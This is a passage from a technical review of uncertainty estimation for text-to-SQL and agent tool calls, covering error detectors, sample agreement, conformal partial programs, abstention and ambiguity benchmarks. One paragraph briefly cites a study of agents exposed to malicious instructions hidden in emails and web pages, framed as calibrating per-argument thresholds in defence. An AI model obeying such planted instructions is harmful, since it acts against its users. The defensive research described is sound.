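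More varied training data didn't solve the detector's problem with new databases. Hasson and Guo also trained it on 67,901 queries over 453 synthetic databases. Its overall AUC on the three test databases was 66.47%, and its AUC for columns rose to 51.72%. Richardson saw a similar drop in models trained to judge whole queries. The best of them had an AUC of 79.8% on familiar databases and 66.2% on new ones. An untrained GPT-4o judge reached 71.0% on the new databases.

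Richardson's results also suggest that checking names misses many errors. GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate on questions that needed three or more joins (45%) as on those that needed none (48%), but it was right only 28% of the time on questions that needed arithmetic, such as a ratio or a percentage. A query that gets a percentage wrong may use all the right tables and columns but swap the numerator and denominator.

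### Why token probabilities did no better than guessing

The poor result for token probabilities is surprising. In 2019, an interactive parser used a simple probability threshold to choose useful questions, and Ramachandran and Sarawagi's product of token probabilities did much better than guessing when judging whole queries. These results are compatible with Hasson and Guo's because a low probability can indicate that a query is wrong without showing where the error is.

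Overconfidence is one possible explanation. OmniSQL-7B is a general code model fine-tuned on a very large set of synthetic questions and queries, which can push nearly every token's probability close to 1. But fine-tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. In the comparison by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the raw probabilities of a fine-tuned T5 were much better calibrated on Spider than those of Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. Overconfidence also doesn't change the AUC if the scores stay in the same order, so it could explain a result of 49% only if the model was just as confident in its wrong components as in its right ones.

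Averaging could also have hidden the uncertainty. Hasson and Guo scored each component by the mean log-probability of its tokens, so a long column name with one doubtful token and several certain ones could look safe, much as "Alex Chen" did. An older parser avoided this problem by picking each column from a list and giving the whole name a single probability. Taking the minimum or product of the token probabilities would also reveal the doubt, but Hasson and Guo compared their detector only with the mean.

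A model's uncertainty may also show up in a different place from the error. The model might be uncertain whether to start a join, and so give the word JOIN a low probability, but then write the wrong table and its columns with high confidence. Some detectors therefore look for points where the query could have branched, or read the model's internal activations.

Labelling errors may also contribute to the result. If the model confidently writes a valid alternative to the reference, the alignment algorithm can mark parts of it wrong, which makes the model look overconfident. If half of the components labelled wrong were actually correct, and the model were as confident in them as in other correct components, a true AUC of 70% would be measured as 60%. Such noise can weaken a useful signal but can't by itself reduce it to chance, so the result probably has more than one cause. Testing the minimum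 token probability on a sample of components labelled by experts would help distinguish the causes.

### Agreement, component by component

The main alternative is to generate several queries for the same question and see which components they share. Suppose 12 of 20 queries add up `employee.wage`, 8 add up `employee.salary`, and they are otherwise the same. The SELECT clause with `employee.wage` has a frequency of 0.60, and the clauses other than SELECT have a frequency of 1. Counting columns instead of clauses would narrow the doubt to `employee.wage`, since `department.name`, which is also in the SELECT clause, appears in all 20 queries.

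This avoids some of the problems with token probabilities. Over many random samples, a component's frequency approaches the total probability that the model will include it, regardless of how many tokens it takes or where the queries diverge. Agreement can also reveal omissions. If 14 of the 20 queries have a date filter and the chosen one doesn't, the missing filter is an obvious thing to ask about. To catch such omissions, the system must count clauses from all the queries, not just the chosen one.

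Some disagreements are harmless, such as a join in one sample and an equivalent nested query in another. Entezari Maleki and colleagues tried grouping queries by the tables, columns and values they mention, regardless of arrangement. This would separate queries that use `wage` from those that use `salary` while ignoring many differences of style. But it would also group the two queries about York's matches together, since they differ only in arrangement.

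Liu, Wang and colleagues used clause frequencies to improve the score for the whole query. Their AUC figures measure how well that score separates right queries from wrong ones, not how often the least frequent clause is the faulty one. It was the faulty one in the shipment example, but anyone building a system that asks users about the least frequent clause would need to know how often this happens across a whole test set.

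Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a mistake that they all contain. If the model gives `wage` a probability of 0.999 each time, there is a 98% chance that all 20 samples will use it. This could easily happen if the user asks about wages but the company keeps its current figures in `salary`. More samples from the same model would hardly help, because they would share the same misreading of the question and the schema.

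Richardson's results fit this explanation. Agreement between whole queries predicted correctness with an AUC of 80.4% on questions that needed a nested query, where an uncertain model tends to produce different attempts. On questions without nesting, arithmetic, grouping or conditional logic, the AUC fell to 63.8%, while a GPT-4o judge reached 75.5%. A judge that reads the question may detect that `wage` is the wrong column even when all 20 samples use it.

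### Looking for known kinds of error

A system can also search a query for specific kinds of mistake. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 warning signals, nine from the database and five from a language model. Each signal points to particular clauses. In one example, the question asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The query searched for "jesenik" in lower case and for the gender "Female", which the database stores as "F". It also joined two tables on columns that don't correspond, and one of the tables was unnecessary. The query returned 0, but the correct answer was 26. A signal that flags conditions matching no rows can catch the lower-case branch name even when the correct answer is unknown.

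That signal was very useful with DIN-SQL, an older system that got only about 39% of the BIRD questions right. Of the queries it flagged, 96% were wrong, and it caught 47% of all the wrong queries. With CHESS, which got 68% right, it caught only 11% of the wrong queries, because better systems make fewer mistakes that are this easy to detect. Another signal flags values that occur in several columns. Of the CHESS queries it flagged, 39% were wrong, compared with 32% of all CHESS queries, so asking the user a question after every such warning would usually be unnecessary.

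Hong and colleagues trained one model to classify the error as one of 12 kinds, including a missing table, so it can report some omissions. A second model then finds the relevant components in the tree. The researchers made much of the training data by deliberately introducing errors into correct queries, so they know exactly what is wrong without having to align two trees. For mistakes that no simple rule could describe, another model proposed a label and a repair, and the researchers kept the label only if the repaired query returned the right result.

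The detector caught 76% of the wrong queries that GPT-4o wrote for BIRD, and 80% of the queries it flagged were wrong. Repairs based on its findings raised accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2%, but with OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 72.3%. The detection figures, like those for SQLens, count whole queries, so a detector gets full credit for flagging a wrong query even if it points to the wrong clause. Successful repairs are only indirect evidence that the detector located the fault, because the model making the repair may find it by itself. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark for error detection, sorts 999 wrong queries into nine main categories of error. Knowing the category narrows the search but may not locate the error, since a column error in a query with six columns could be in any of them.

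In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) directly test whether a model can locate a fault, although in whole data pipelines instead of single queries. They plant a fault in a working pipeline, so they know where it is, and ask a model to find it from its effects. In one case, a table of exchange rates is a day out of date, and a revenue figure three steps later is $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. Seven proprietary models identified the faulty object 48% of the time on average. An average of 18% of each model's correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the evidence linking the fault to its effect, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

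## Marking uncertain parts with statistical guarantees

A detector gives each component a score, and components that score below a cut-off are marked as doubtful. A cut-off chosen by eye gives no guarantee about how many errors will go unmarked. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses labelled examples to set the cut-off so that the system misses the right answer no more often than a chosen rate. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set grows when the model is less certain.

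### Setting a threshold from examples

Suppose the calendar agent has to choose an attendee, and its developer knows the right attendee for 99 past requests. These requests are the calibration set, and the model must not have seen them in training. For each one, the developer subtracts the model's probability for the right person from 1. Suppose the 90th of the 99 results, in ascending order, is 0.70. For every new request, the system then returns everyone with a probability of at least 0.30. If Alex Chen has 0.60 and another Alex has 0.38, it returns both.

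This works regardless of how good the model is. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, which puts the right person in the set. An overconfident model can still meet the 90% target, but its sets will be larger.

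A different 99 requests would have produced a different threshold, and the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee treats bad luck in the calibration set separately from misses on new requests:

P[ P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is taken over new requests, and ε is the share of them on which the set may miss the right answer. The outer probability is taken over calibration sets, and δ is the chance that an unrepresentative one led to a threshold with a miss rate above ε.

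To get this guarantee, an algorithm allows at most k misses on the n calibration examples, where k is the largest number that satisfies

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ, summing from i = 0 to k

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. The sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer misses if the true miss rate were ε. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 100 examples, k is only 3. With 1,000 examples it is about 78, much closer to the target of 10%, so a larger calibration set usually allows smaller prediction sets.

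### Programs with holes

A set of two names is easy to read, but a set of programs usually isn't. If a query has ten places with four plausible choices each, there are over a million possible queries, and a set containing 1% of them has more than 10,000.

One solution is to return a few complete programs. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many samples a model must generate so that, with a chosen probability, at least one passes all the tests. A user would still have to compare the programs to see where they differ.

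Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, instead keep one program and replace its uncertain parts with holes. In one of their examples, from Spider, the model wrote a query that counts American car makers. With its table aliases written out, it reads:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries
JOIN car_makers ON countries.countryid = car_makers.country
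WHERE countries.countryname = 'usa'
```

The reference query also joins a table of car models, so it counts models instead of makers. The algorithm returned this partial program:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries
JOIN ?? ON ??
WHERE countries.countryname = 'usa'
```

Each `??` is a hole that can hold any sequence of tokens, and the partial program stands for every complete program that filling the holes can produce. These include the reference query, which has `car_makers` in the first hole and the original condition followed by the missing join in the second. A hole can therefore cover something that the model left out, which a score for each written component can't do.

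Only a whole subtree of the AST can become a hole. The algorithm can turn `print([1,2,3])` into `print([??])` or `print(??)`, but not into `print([??)`, which has an unmatched bracket. It also caps the number of holes, typically at between one and three. Without the cap, a long list could turn into a long row of holes.

To choose the holes, the algorithm gives each leaf of the tree a cost, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It then removes as few components as possible while keeping the total cost of the rest below a limit. In the meeting call, the costs are 0.51 for Alex Chen, 0.02 for the date, 0.11 for the time and 0.01 for the notification. With a limit of 0.2, one hole is enough:

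```
reschedule_meeting(attendee=??, date="2026-12-11", time="15:00", notify=true)
```

With a limit of 0.1, the algorithm must also remove the time. If it is allowed only one hole, it must remove the whole call, because no smaller subtree contains both the attendee and the time.

Calibration selects one limit for all queries. For each calibration example, the algorithm computes partial programs at different limits, and any hole at one limit must remain a hole at every lower limit. The resulting sets are nested, so lowering the limit can add programs to a set but never remove any, and the number of misses cannot rise. The algorithm picks the highest limit with no more than k misses. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) applies similar structured sets to image labels as well as code.

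The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because calibration counts actual misses. However, poor probabilities make the holes larger. In the extreme case, the whole program becomes one hole, which is useless even though it meets any target.

Omissions are a weak point of this guarantee. Khakhar and colleagues treat a set as containing the reference if every component outside the holes also occurs in the reference tree. Taken literally, this check would accept a query that is missing only its WHERE clause, even if the query had no holes. The omission could then count as covered although nothing in the partial program marks it.

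### How large the holes are

Khakhar and colleagues tested the algorithm on Spider with PICARD, a version of T5 that can write only valid SQL, and on Python problems with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They set δ to 0.01. At ε = 0.15, the algorithm removed about 45% of the nodes in the SQL trees and 55% of those in the Python trees. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the least likely node, cut about 55% of the SQL nodes and 65% of the Python nodes. In every test, the sets contained the reference at least as often as the guarantee required.

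These holes are large for the number of errors they had to cover. PICARD's top choice matched the reference about 70% of the time, so the sets had to cover only half of the wrong queries to reach 85%, yet doing so removed almost half of the average query. Codex's top choice was right about 74% of the time. Listing more of either model's most likely programs would have helped only slightly.

Allowing a second or third hole made little difference. Khakhar and colleagues suggest this is because most errors are localised, though they say this needs more analysis. One hole may also have covered so much of the tree that a second added little.

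Some holes also cover harmless differences. In a query about stadiums and concerts, the algorithm left one hole for a year, where the model had 2013 and the reference had 2014, and another for the GROUP BY column. The model and the reference took that column from different tables, but the query joins the tables on those two columns, so either gives the same groups. The algorithm had to cover the difference because it compared the query with a single reference.

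*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling 20 more programs for each calibration problem and accepting any that pass the tests. It also drops the nesting rule and uses statistical tests to find limits that keep the miss rate below the target. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, its method removed 24.5% fewer nodes than the best earlier method at a target miss rate of 15%.

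Higher targets still mean losing a lot of code. The table comes from a variant that uses less computation by skipping some of the tests during calibration, so it treats some wrong programs as correct. Each row corresponds to a different tolerated share of these mistakes.

| Sets that contain a correct program | Nodes removed |
|---|---|
| 66.5% | 3.4% |
| 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 88.5% | 71.8% |

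With 71.8% of a program missing, a user would have to write most of it, and a system would struggle to turn the missing part into a short question. Khakhar and colleagues didn't test partial programs with users, and they note that comparing ways of showing uncertainty would require user studies.

### Branching points

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, look for uncertainty before a query is written. Their system, Reliable Text-to-SQL (RTS), works on schema linking, the step that chooses which tables and columns a question needs. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to list these tables and columns, and restricted its output to names in the schema.

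The model's output probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong links, and no threshold on such probabilities would separate the two well. This makes overconfidence a more plausible reason why token probabilities failed on OmniSQL-7B, which is also fine-tuned.

Chen and colleagues instead look for branching points, tokens where the model's list departs from the reference list. If the right tables are `employee` and `department`, but the model writes `employee` and then starts on `payroll`, the first token of `payroll` is a branching point. The researchers replace that token with the correct one, let the model continue, and check whether it departs again. Over 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points.

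Most faulty lists therefore come from one or two bad choices, and the model gets the rest right once someone corrects them. This is more direct evidence of localised errors than the finding that one large hole usually suffices. But a list of tables is much shorter than a query, so there are fewer places where errors can occur.

RTS finds branching points without a reference by using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network for every layer to predict from the hidden state whether a token is a branching point. On BIRD, these networks had an average AUC of 97.16% for tables and 96.70% for columns. The earlier classifier that checked queries against the schema reached 76.51%, although its task was harder because it judged every kind of component in a finished query. The hidden states evidently contain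 information about errors that the output probabilities don't show.

Conformal prediction then turns each detector's score into a set of labels, which can be "branching point", "not a branching point" or both. At an error level of 0.1, the set contains the right label for at least 90% of tokens. RTS combines the five best detectors. A simple majority vote can exclude the right label only when at least half of the detectors' sets omit it. This can happen on at most 20% of tokens, because otherwise the detectors' average miss rate would be above 10%. The combined set is therefore guaranteed to contain the right label for at least 80% of tokens.

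RTS uses a slightly stricter vote. It counts the detectors' votes in random order and keeps a label only if, at every stage of the count, at least half of the votes so far support it. The guarantee is still 80%, but the researchers found that false alarms no longer rose as they added detectors.

The 80% guarantee applies to all tokens together, and few tokens are branching points. If 2% of tokens were branching points, a detector that never flagged a token would classify 98% of tokens correctly and satisfy the guarantee. In the tests, RTS caught branching points more often than the guaranteed rate, but the theorem alone doesn't ensure this.

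### Abstaining or asking

When RTS flags a token, it identifies the table or column the token belongs to. It can then abstain, or ask a second model or a person whether that item is relevant to the question. If the person rejects a table, RTS asks for the right one and the model continues from there. The table shows the results on BIRD. "Exact" is the share of answered questions for which the model chose exactly the right tables or columns.

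| Response to an alarm | Tables: answered | Tables: exact | Columns: answered | Columns: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79.70% | 100% | 75.32% |
| Abstain | 68.13% | 98.89% | 64.46% | 97.38% |
| Ask a second model | 86.90% | 90.80% | 79.68% | 89.76% |
| Ask a person | 100% | 96.90% | 100% | 96.02% |

For tables, abstention rejected about 32 of every 100 questions, of which the model would have got 19 wrong and 13 right. The second model prevented most of the unnecessary refusals, but it also let more wrong links through.

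Some of the refusals were unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, discusses a lower limit on abstention. If a model is wrong at a rate μ, and the answers it gives may be wrong at a rate of at most α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of requests. Reaching this minimum would require every refusal to fall on a wrong answer. For table linking, μ is 0.203 and the error rate after abstention is 0.011, so the minimum is 19.4%. RTS abstained on 31.87%, about 12 points more than a perfect detector would need.

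Asking a person avoids this limit because a correct reply repairs the link. Abstention produces the right tables for about 67 of every 100 questions, and asking produces them for about 97, provided the person replies accurately.

Chen and colleagues tested that assumption with ten undergraduates who had never used SQL and ten students who knew it. The participants judged whether tables and columns were relevant to 100 BIRD questions that ranged from simple to challenging.

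| Group | Tables: exact | Columns: exact |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Experts | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Both groups' final results were far better than the model's unaided results. Beginners had the most trouble with columns in challenging questions, where 89% of their replies were right. They struggled with abbreviated names, such as `T-BIL` for total bilirubin (a blood test measurement), and with the schema, which RTS showed as the code that defines the tables. Plain descriptions of the columns might therefore help beginners more than better detection would.

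The participants answered questions about requests that other people had written. The study therefore shows that people can read a schema well enough to help. Users would also know what they meant by their own requests, so they might find some of the questions easier.

Better links also improved the final SQL. With DeepSeek-7B writing the queries, accuracy on BIRD was 64.72% using the links from RTS and human feedback, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method with the same model. Perfect links would have raised it only to 66.21%. About a third of the queries were wrong even when the model had the right tables and columns, so asking about schema links could not have fixed them. *Reliable End-to-End Text-to-SQL Generation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves from schema linking to complete queries, using a conformal threshold based on how much the results of sampled queries vary.

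### Limits of the guarantees

A guarantee of 85% is an average over all queries, so the chance of being covered can be lower for some of them. If three quarters of the questions are easy and the sets cover 95% of those, they can cover only 55% of the hard ones and still average 85%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a finite sample can't give an exact guarantee for each individual prompt without strong assumptions. A user who sees a partial query therefore can't tell from the guarantee alone whether it is one of the failures.

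A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one kind of argument. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents exposed to malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, but the arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes too. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 arguments name a recipient or an account. A 1% limit on errors across all arguments allows 10 errors per 1,000. If all 10 are in those 120 arguments, their error rate is 8.3%.

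Rahman and colleagues therefore group arguments by role, such as recipient, password or message text, and calibrate a threshold for each role. Their method can also hold back one argument without rejecting the others. Calibrating RTS separately on branching points would similarly prevent the many easy tokens from hiding missed errors. But each group needs enough examples. With n examples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples. For passwords and other credentials, the calibration sets had at most 22 examples.

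The guarantee also depends on the labels in the calibration set. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu and colleagues sampled 50 SQL queries for each question, answered with one from the largest group that returned the same result, and abstained when that group was too small. They set the minimum group size so that no more than 10% of all questions, including those the system declined, should get a wrong answer. According to two SQL experts, 20.0% of all questions got a wrong answer with one model and 17.2% with another.

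In the calibration, a query counted as correct if it returned the reference result on one database, but some wrong queries do so by chance. Liu and colleagues also checked the queries on many versions of each database. This stricter check raised the measured share of wrong answers by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points across four models. But its labels were also unreliable. The experts judged only 36–37% of the rejected answers to be wrong, and they found errors in 15–18% of the accepted ones.

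A change of database or users can break exchangeability, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Chen and colleagues assume that new questions resemble their training data and leave other cases to future work. Kotte tested thresholds on new datasets for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, where the model's error rate was already above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting them after each observed error didn't reduce that number. A monitor that received the correct answer for every item detected the problem and certified none of the 16 transfers.

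Thresholds can still work on new databases, even without a guarantee. Liu and colleagues used the stricter labels to set thresholds on nine Spider databases, then applied those thresholds to ten others. Judged by the same labels, between 9.5% and 10.4% of questions got a wrong answer, against a target of 10%. All 19 databases come from one benchmark, so switching between them is a milder change than moving from a benchmark to a company's own data.

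## Ambiguous requests and model mistakes

A low score or a hole in a query shows which part of an action is doubtful but not why, and the reason affects what the agent should do next. Specification uncertainty arises when the request leaves unclear what the user wants. Model uncertainty arises when the model may misread or mistranslate a clear request. Usually only the user can clarify an unclear request, but an agent can often catch its own misreading by checking.

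### Three calendars and one score

In the meeting example, the user typed "Move my meeting with Alex to Friday afternoon", and the attendee value "Alex Chen" had a confidence of 0.60. Suppose the calendar contains meetings with Alex Chen and Alex Kim. The request fits both, so even a perfect reader would be unsure. The agent should ask which Alex the user means.

Now suppose the calendar contains only one Alex, Alex Chen, but the model confuses him with Alice Chan. It gives Chen a probability of 0.60 and Chan most of the rest. The user's request is already clear, so asking whether they meant Alex or Alice would make them repeat themselves. The agent should search the calendar for "Alex", find one meeting and move it.

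Finally, suppose Alex has cancelled and the calendar has no meeting with anyone named Alex. The model takes Alex Chen from the contact list, again with a confidence of 0.60. Asking "Which Alex?" wouldn't help, because no answer leads to a call that works. The agent should instead tell the user that it can't find the meeting.

A search can distinguish these calendars because it finds two meetings, one or none, whereas the score is 0.60 for all three. But a search only helps when the uncertainty is about something the system has on record, and no record shows what time the user meant by "afternoon".

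In *Know What I don’t Know*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that roughly 11% of about 3,000 failed questions from a commercial text-to-SQL product were ambiguous and 9% were unanswerable. One ambiguous question asked about the licences of "Jack", a name that appeared in both the Engineer and the Constructor columns. One unanswerable question asked for model names from a table that listed only brands, and the product returned the brands. The other 80% were neither, so the parser had presumably failed on clear requests, and asking those users what they meant would have achieved little. Newer models make fewer mistakes on clear requests, so ambiguous and unanswerable ones probably account for a larger share of failures today.

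Researchers have long treated impossible requests as a separate problem. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (2020) distinguishes ambiguous questions from several unanswerable kinds, including small talk and questions that need information from outside the database. Questions about missing values are among the hardest unanswerable questions to detect, according to *Query Carefully* (2025). If a user asks for the number of private hospitals and the table doesn't record who owns each hospital, a query can still run and return 0, which looks like an answer.

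### Measuring the causes separately

Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, made the first systematic attempt to measure the causes of a parser's uncertainty. They distinguished three:

- **Model uncertainty** comes from the network's parameters. To measure it, they ran the parser 30 times, each time setting a random tenth of the values in certain layers to zero (a technique called dropout), and computed how much the output's probability varied. They also added random noise, and used the output's probability itself.
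- **Data uncertainty** comes from gaps in the training data. They counted the unknown words in a request and estimated how probable the request was, given the requests in the training data.
- **Input uncertainty** comes from ambiguity, as in "the flight is at 9 o'clock", which could mean morning or evening. They measured the entropy of the output and how close together the probabilities of the ten best candidates were.

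In the terms used here, input uncertainty is specification uncertainty, and the other two are both forms of model uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees to combine the measures into one confidence score. They tested it on IFTTT, a collection of short "if this, then that" automations, and DJANGO, which pairs lines of Python code with English descriptions. The table gives Spearman correlations between confidence and output quality, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

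| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| All measures | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| All except model uncertainty | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| All except data uncertainty | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| All except input uncertainty | 0.608 | 0.785 |

The combined score was clearly better than probability alone, but leaving out any one group of measures made little difference, which suggests the groups overlap. On IFTTT, the spread among the top candidates (a measure of ambiguity) correlated at 0.83 with the dropout measure and 0.88 with the output's probability, but only 0.76 with entropy, the other measure of ambiguity. The number of unknown words correlated at about 0.3 or less with all of these, so it adds separate information. The measures of ambiguity and of model uncertainty mostly rise and fall together, probably because a strong second candidate affects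 them all, regardless of its cause.

Dong and colleagues also traced uncertainty back to the words of the request. They used the variance of each output token as its starting score and passed that score backwards through the network. At each neuron, the method divides the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If there are two and one contributed three times as much as the other, a score of 0.8 splits into 0.6 and 0.2. A word's score is the total that reaches it. In the meeting example, most of the uncertainty about the attendee should end up on "Alex".

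They compared this with a simpler method based on attention weights, which indicate how strongly the parser relies on each word as it generates its output. The table shows the share of each method's list of most uncertain words that matched a reference list.

| Method | IFTTT, top 2 | IFTTT, top 4 | DJANGO, top 2 | DJANGO, top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 52.5% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
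| Passing uncertainty back | 60.8% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 78.8% |

The reference list is the weak point of this test. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew which words were causing the uncertainty. As a substitute, they added noise to one word at a time and treated the words that most disturbed the output as the uncertain ones. This measures how sensitive the parser is to a word, and it could be very sensitive to a perfectly clear word such as "Friday". Both lists also come from the same network, so they can agree without either being right. The top-four figures are also less impressive than they look, because short requests produce high overlap by chance. For the IFTTT request "post calendar event to facebook", picking four of the five words at random would give an average overlap of 80%.

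### One reading or several

Any measure based on outputs assumes that an ambiguous request will produce competing outputs. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AmbiQT, a benchmark of over 3,000 questions that each have two valid SQL queries, created by altering Spider's databases. For example, "List the ids of all students" becomes ambiguous when the table has both an admission number and a roll number. A well-calibrated parser should rank the two queries close together, so both should appear among its top five.

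| Source of ambiguity | T5-3B: at least one | T5-3B: both | ChatGPT: at least one | ChatGPT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar columns | 59.0% | 11.7% | 52.7% | 22.7% |
| Two similar tables | 57.9% | 21.9% | 55.7% | 37.3% |
| Join needed or not | 86.8% | 27.8% | 77.8% | 15.6% |
| Total already stored or not | 58.4% | 15.8% | 57.4% | 8.9% |

The models' queries usually reflected only one reading of an ambiguous question. When a question asked for students' names and the table had `full_name` and `given_name`, none of T5's five queries used `full_name`. Three used `given_name` with different groupings, and the other two used `name` and `giving_name`, which don't exist. An agreement score would register these differences, but none of them reflect the ambiguity between `full_name` and `given_name`. Considering more candidates during the search generally made coverage worse, because it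 produced more variants of the same reading.

In the *AMBROSIA* benchmark (2024), the ambiguity is in the wording of the question. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" doesn't make clear whether the budget applies to both genres, and looking at the database doesn't help. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested newer models on this benchmark, which they had also created. They told the models to look for ambiguity and write a query for each reading, up to five. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 covered every valid reading for only 16.0% of the ambiguous questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5%. On average, each model found about half of a question's readings. Each question has two or three, so finding exactly one every time would average about 45%.

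GPT-5.4 also often treated clear questions as ambiguous. On these questions, its answers included the right query 82.2% of the time, but on average only 53.8% of the queries it offered were right. The two figures would be equal if it had written one query per question, so it must often have added readings the question didn't support.

Training helped much more than extra reasoning. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with rewards for covering all the readings of ambiguous questions and for not adding extra queries for clear ones. The share of ambiguous questions with every reading covered rose from 3.8% to 74.1%. Their earlier method, in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), writes out the readings before any SQL. It found at least one valid reading 87.8% of the time but all of them only 30.5% of the time, and about a quarter of its queries were right.

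The kind of ambiguity also seems to matter. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, without the special training, covered every reading for 38.2% of AmbiQT's questions but only 18.3% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous ones. Overlapping names may therefore be easier to notice than ambiguous grammar, which is encouraging for the case of the two Alexes. But real requests may be harder than either benchmark. *ARCS* (2026) points out that each benchmark question has at most one ambiguity, and that researchers built or altered the databases to create it.

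Saparina and Lapata also tested whether repeated sampling would reveal the missing readings. They gave Qwen3 4B an ordinary text-to-SQL prompt and sampled ten answers to each ambiguous question. The ten answers never covered every reading of any question, and the average share of readings found rose only from 21.2% with one answer to 24.2% with ten. They conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity.

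That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The experiments used the developers' recommended settings, under which the model samples at each step only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. If one reading had a probability of 0.85 at the point where the queries diverge and the other had 0.15, the second would never appear. The token probabilities might show the ambiguity, but a system that relies on agreement between ordinary samples would miss it.

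Prompting for a second reading works better. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one prompt to get the most likely reading and a second prompt, which includes that reading, to get a different one. The system runs a query for each and keeps both readings only if the results differ. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", applying the price to both kinds of business gives two results, and applying it only to the wellness programs gives six. This check can discard a real ambiguity, because Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) found in *AskWise* that two readings can give the same results on current data and different results after a correction.

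With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system covered every reading of 75.8% of AMBROSIA's questions, compared with 59.0% for a single prompt requesting all the readings. These figures include clear questions, which make up 70% of the test set, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5.4's 16.0%. When the model had the database's structure but not its contents, the figures fell to 70.1% and 52.0%. The system also produced more results than there were valid readings on 33% of questions, so some users would have to choose between meanings their requests didn't have.

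### Asking for two scores

Another approach is to have the model report the two kinds of doubt separately. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to give two numbers at each step. The first, request uncertainty, is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if the agent would have to guess at a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and gives the second number, its confidence that the action will help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

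Each method was tested on 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 100 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Matsnev made half of the tasks vague, for example by removing a product's colour or the place to put a mug. An agent that asked about a vague task received the full version.

Across five models and two benchmarks, the two-score prompt had a higher F1 than a prompt that asked for only one confidence score in nine of ten comparisons. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of vague tasks that led the agent to ask. The average gain was about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows how often each agent asked when it used two scores. The figures for clear tasks follow from Matsnev's precision, recall and accuracy.

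| Model | Shop: vague | Shop: clear | Household: vague | Household: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70% | 58% | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 51% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 84% | 73% | 30% |

A good agent would ask about nearly all the vague tasks and very few of the clear ones. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked the fewest unnecessary questions, but it missed half of the vague tasks. In the shop, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about clear tasks more often than vague ones, and Qwen chose when to ask no better than chance. An agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67, which matches or beats seven of the ten results. The large gain over a single score is therefore due more to how poor the single score was than to how well the agents chose when to ask.

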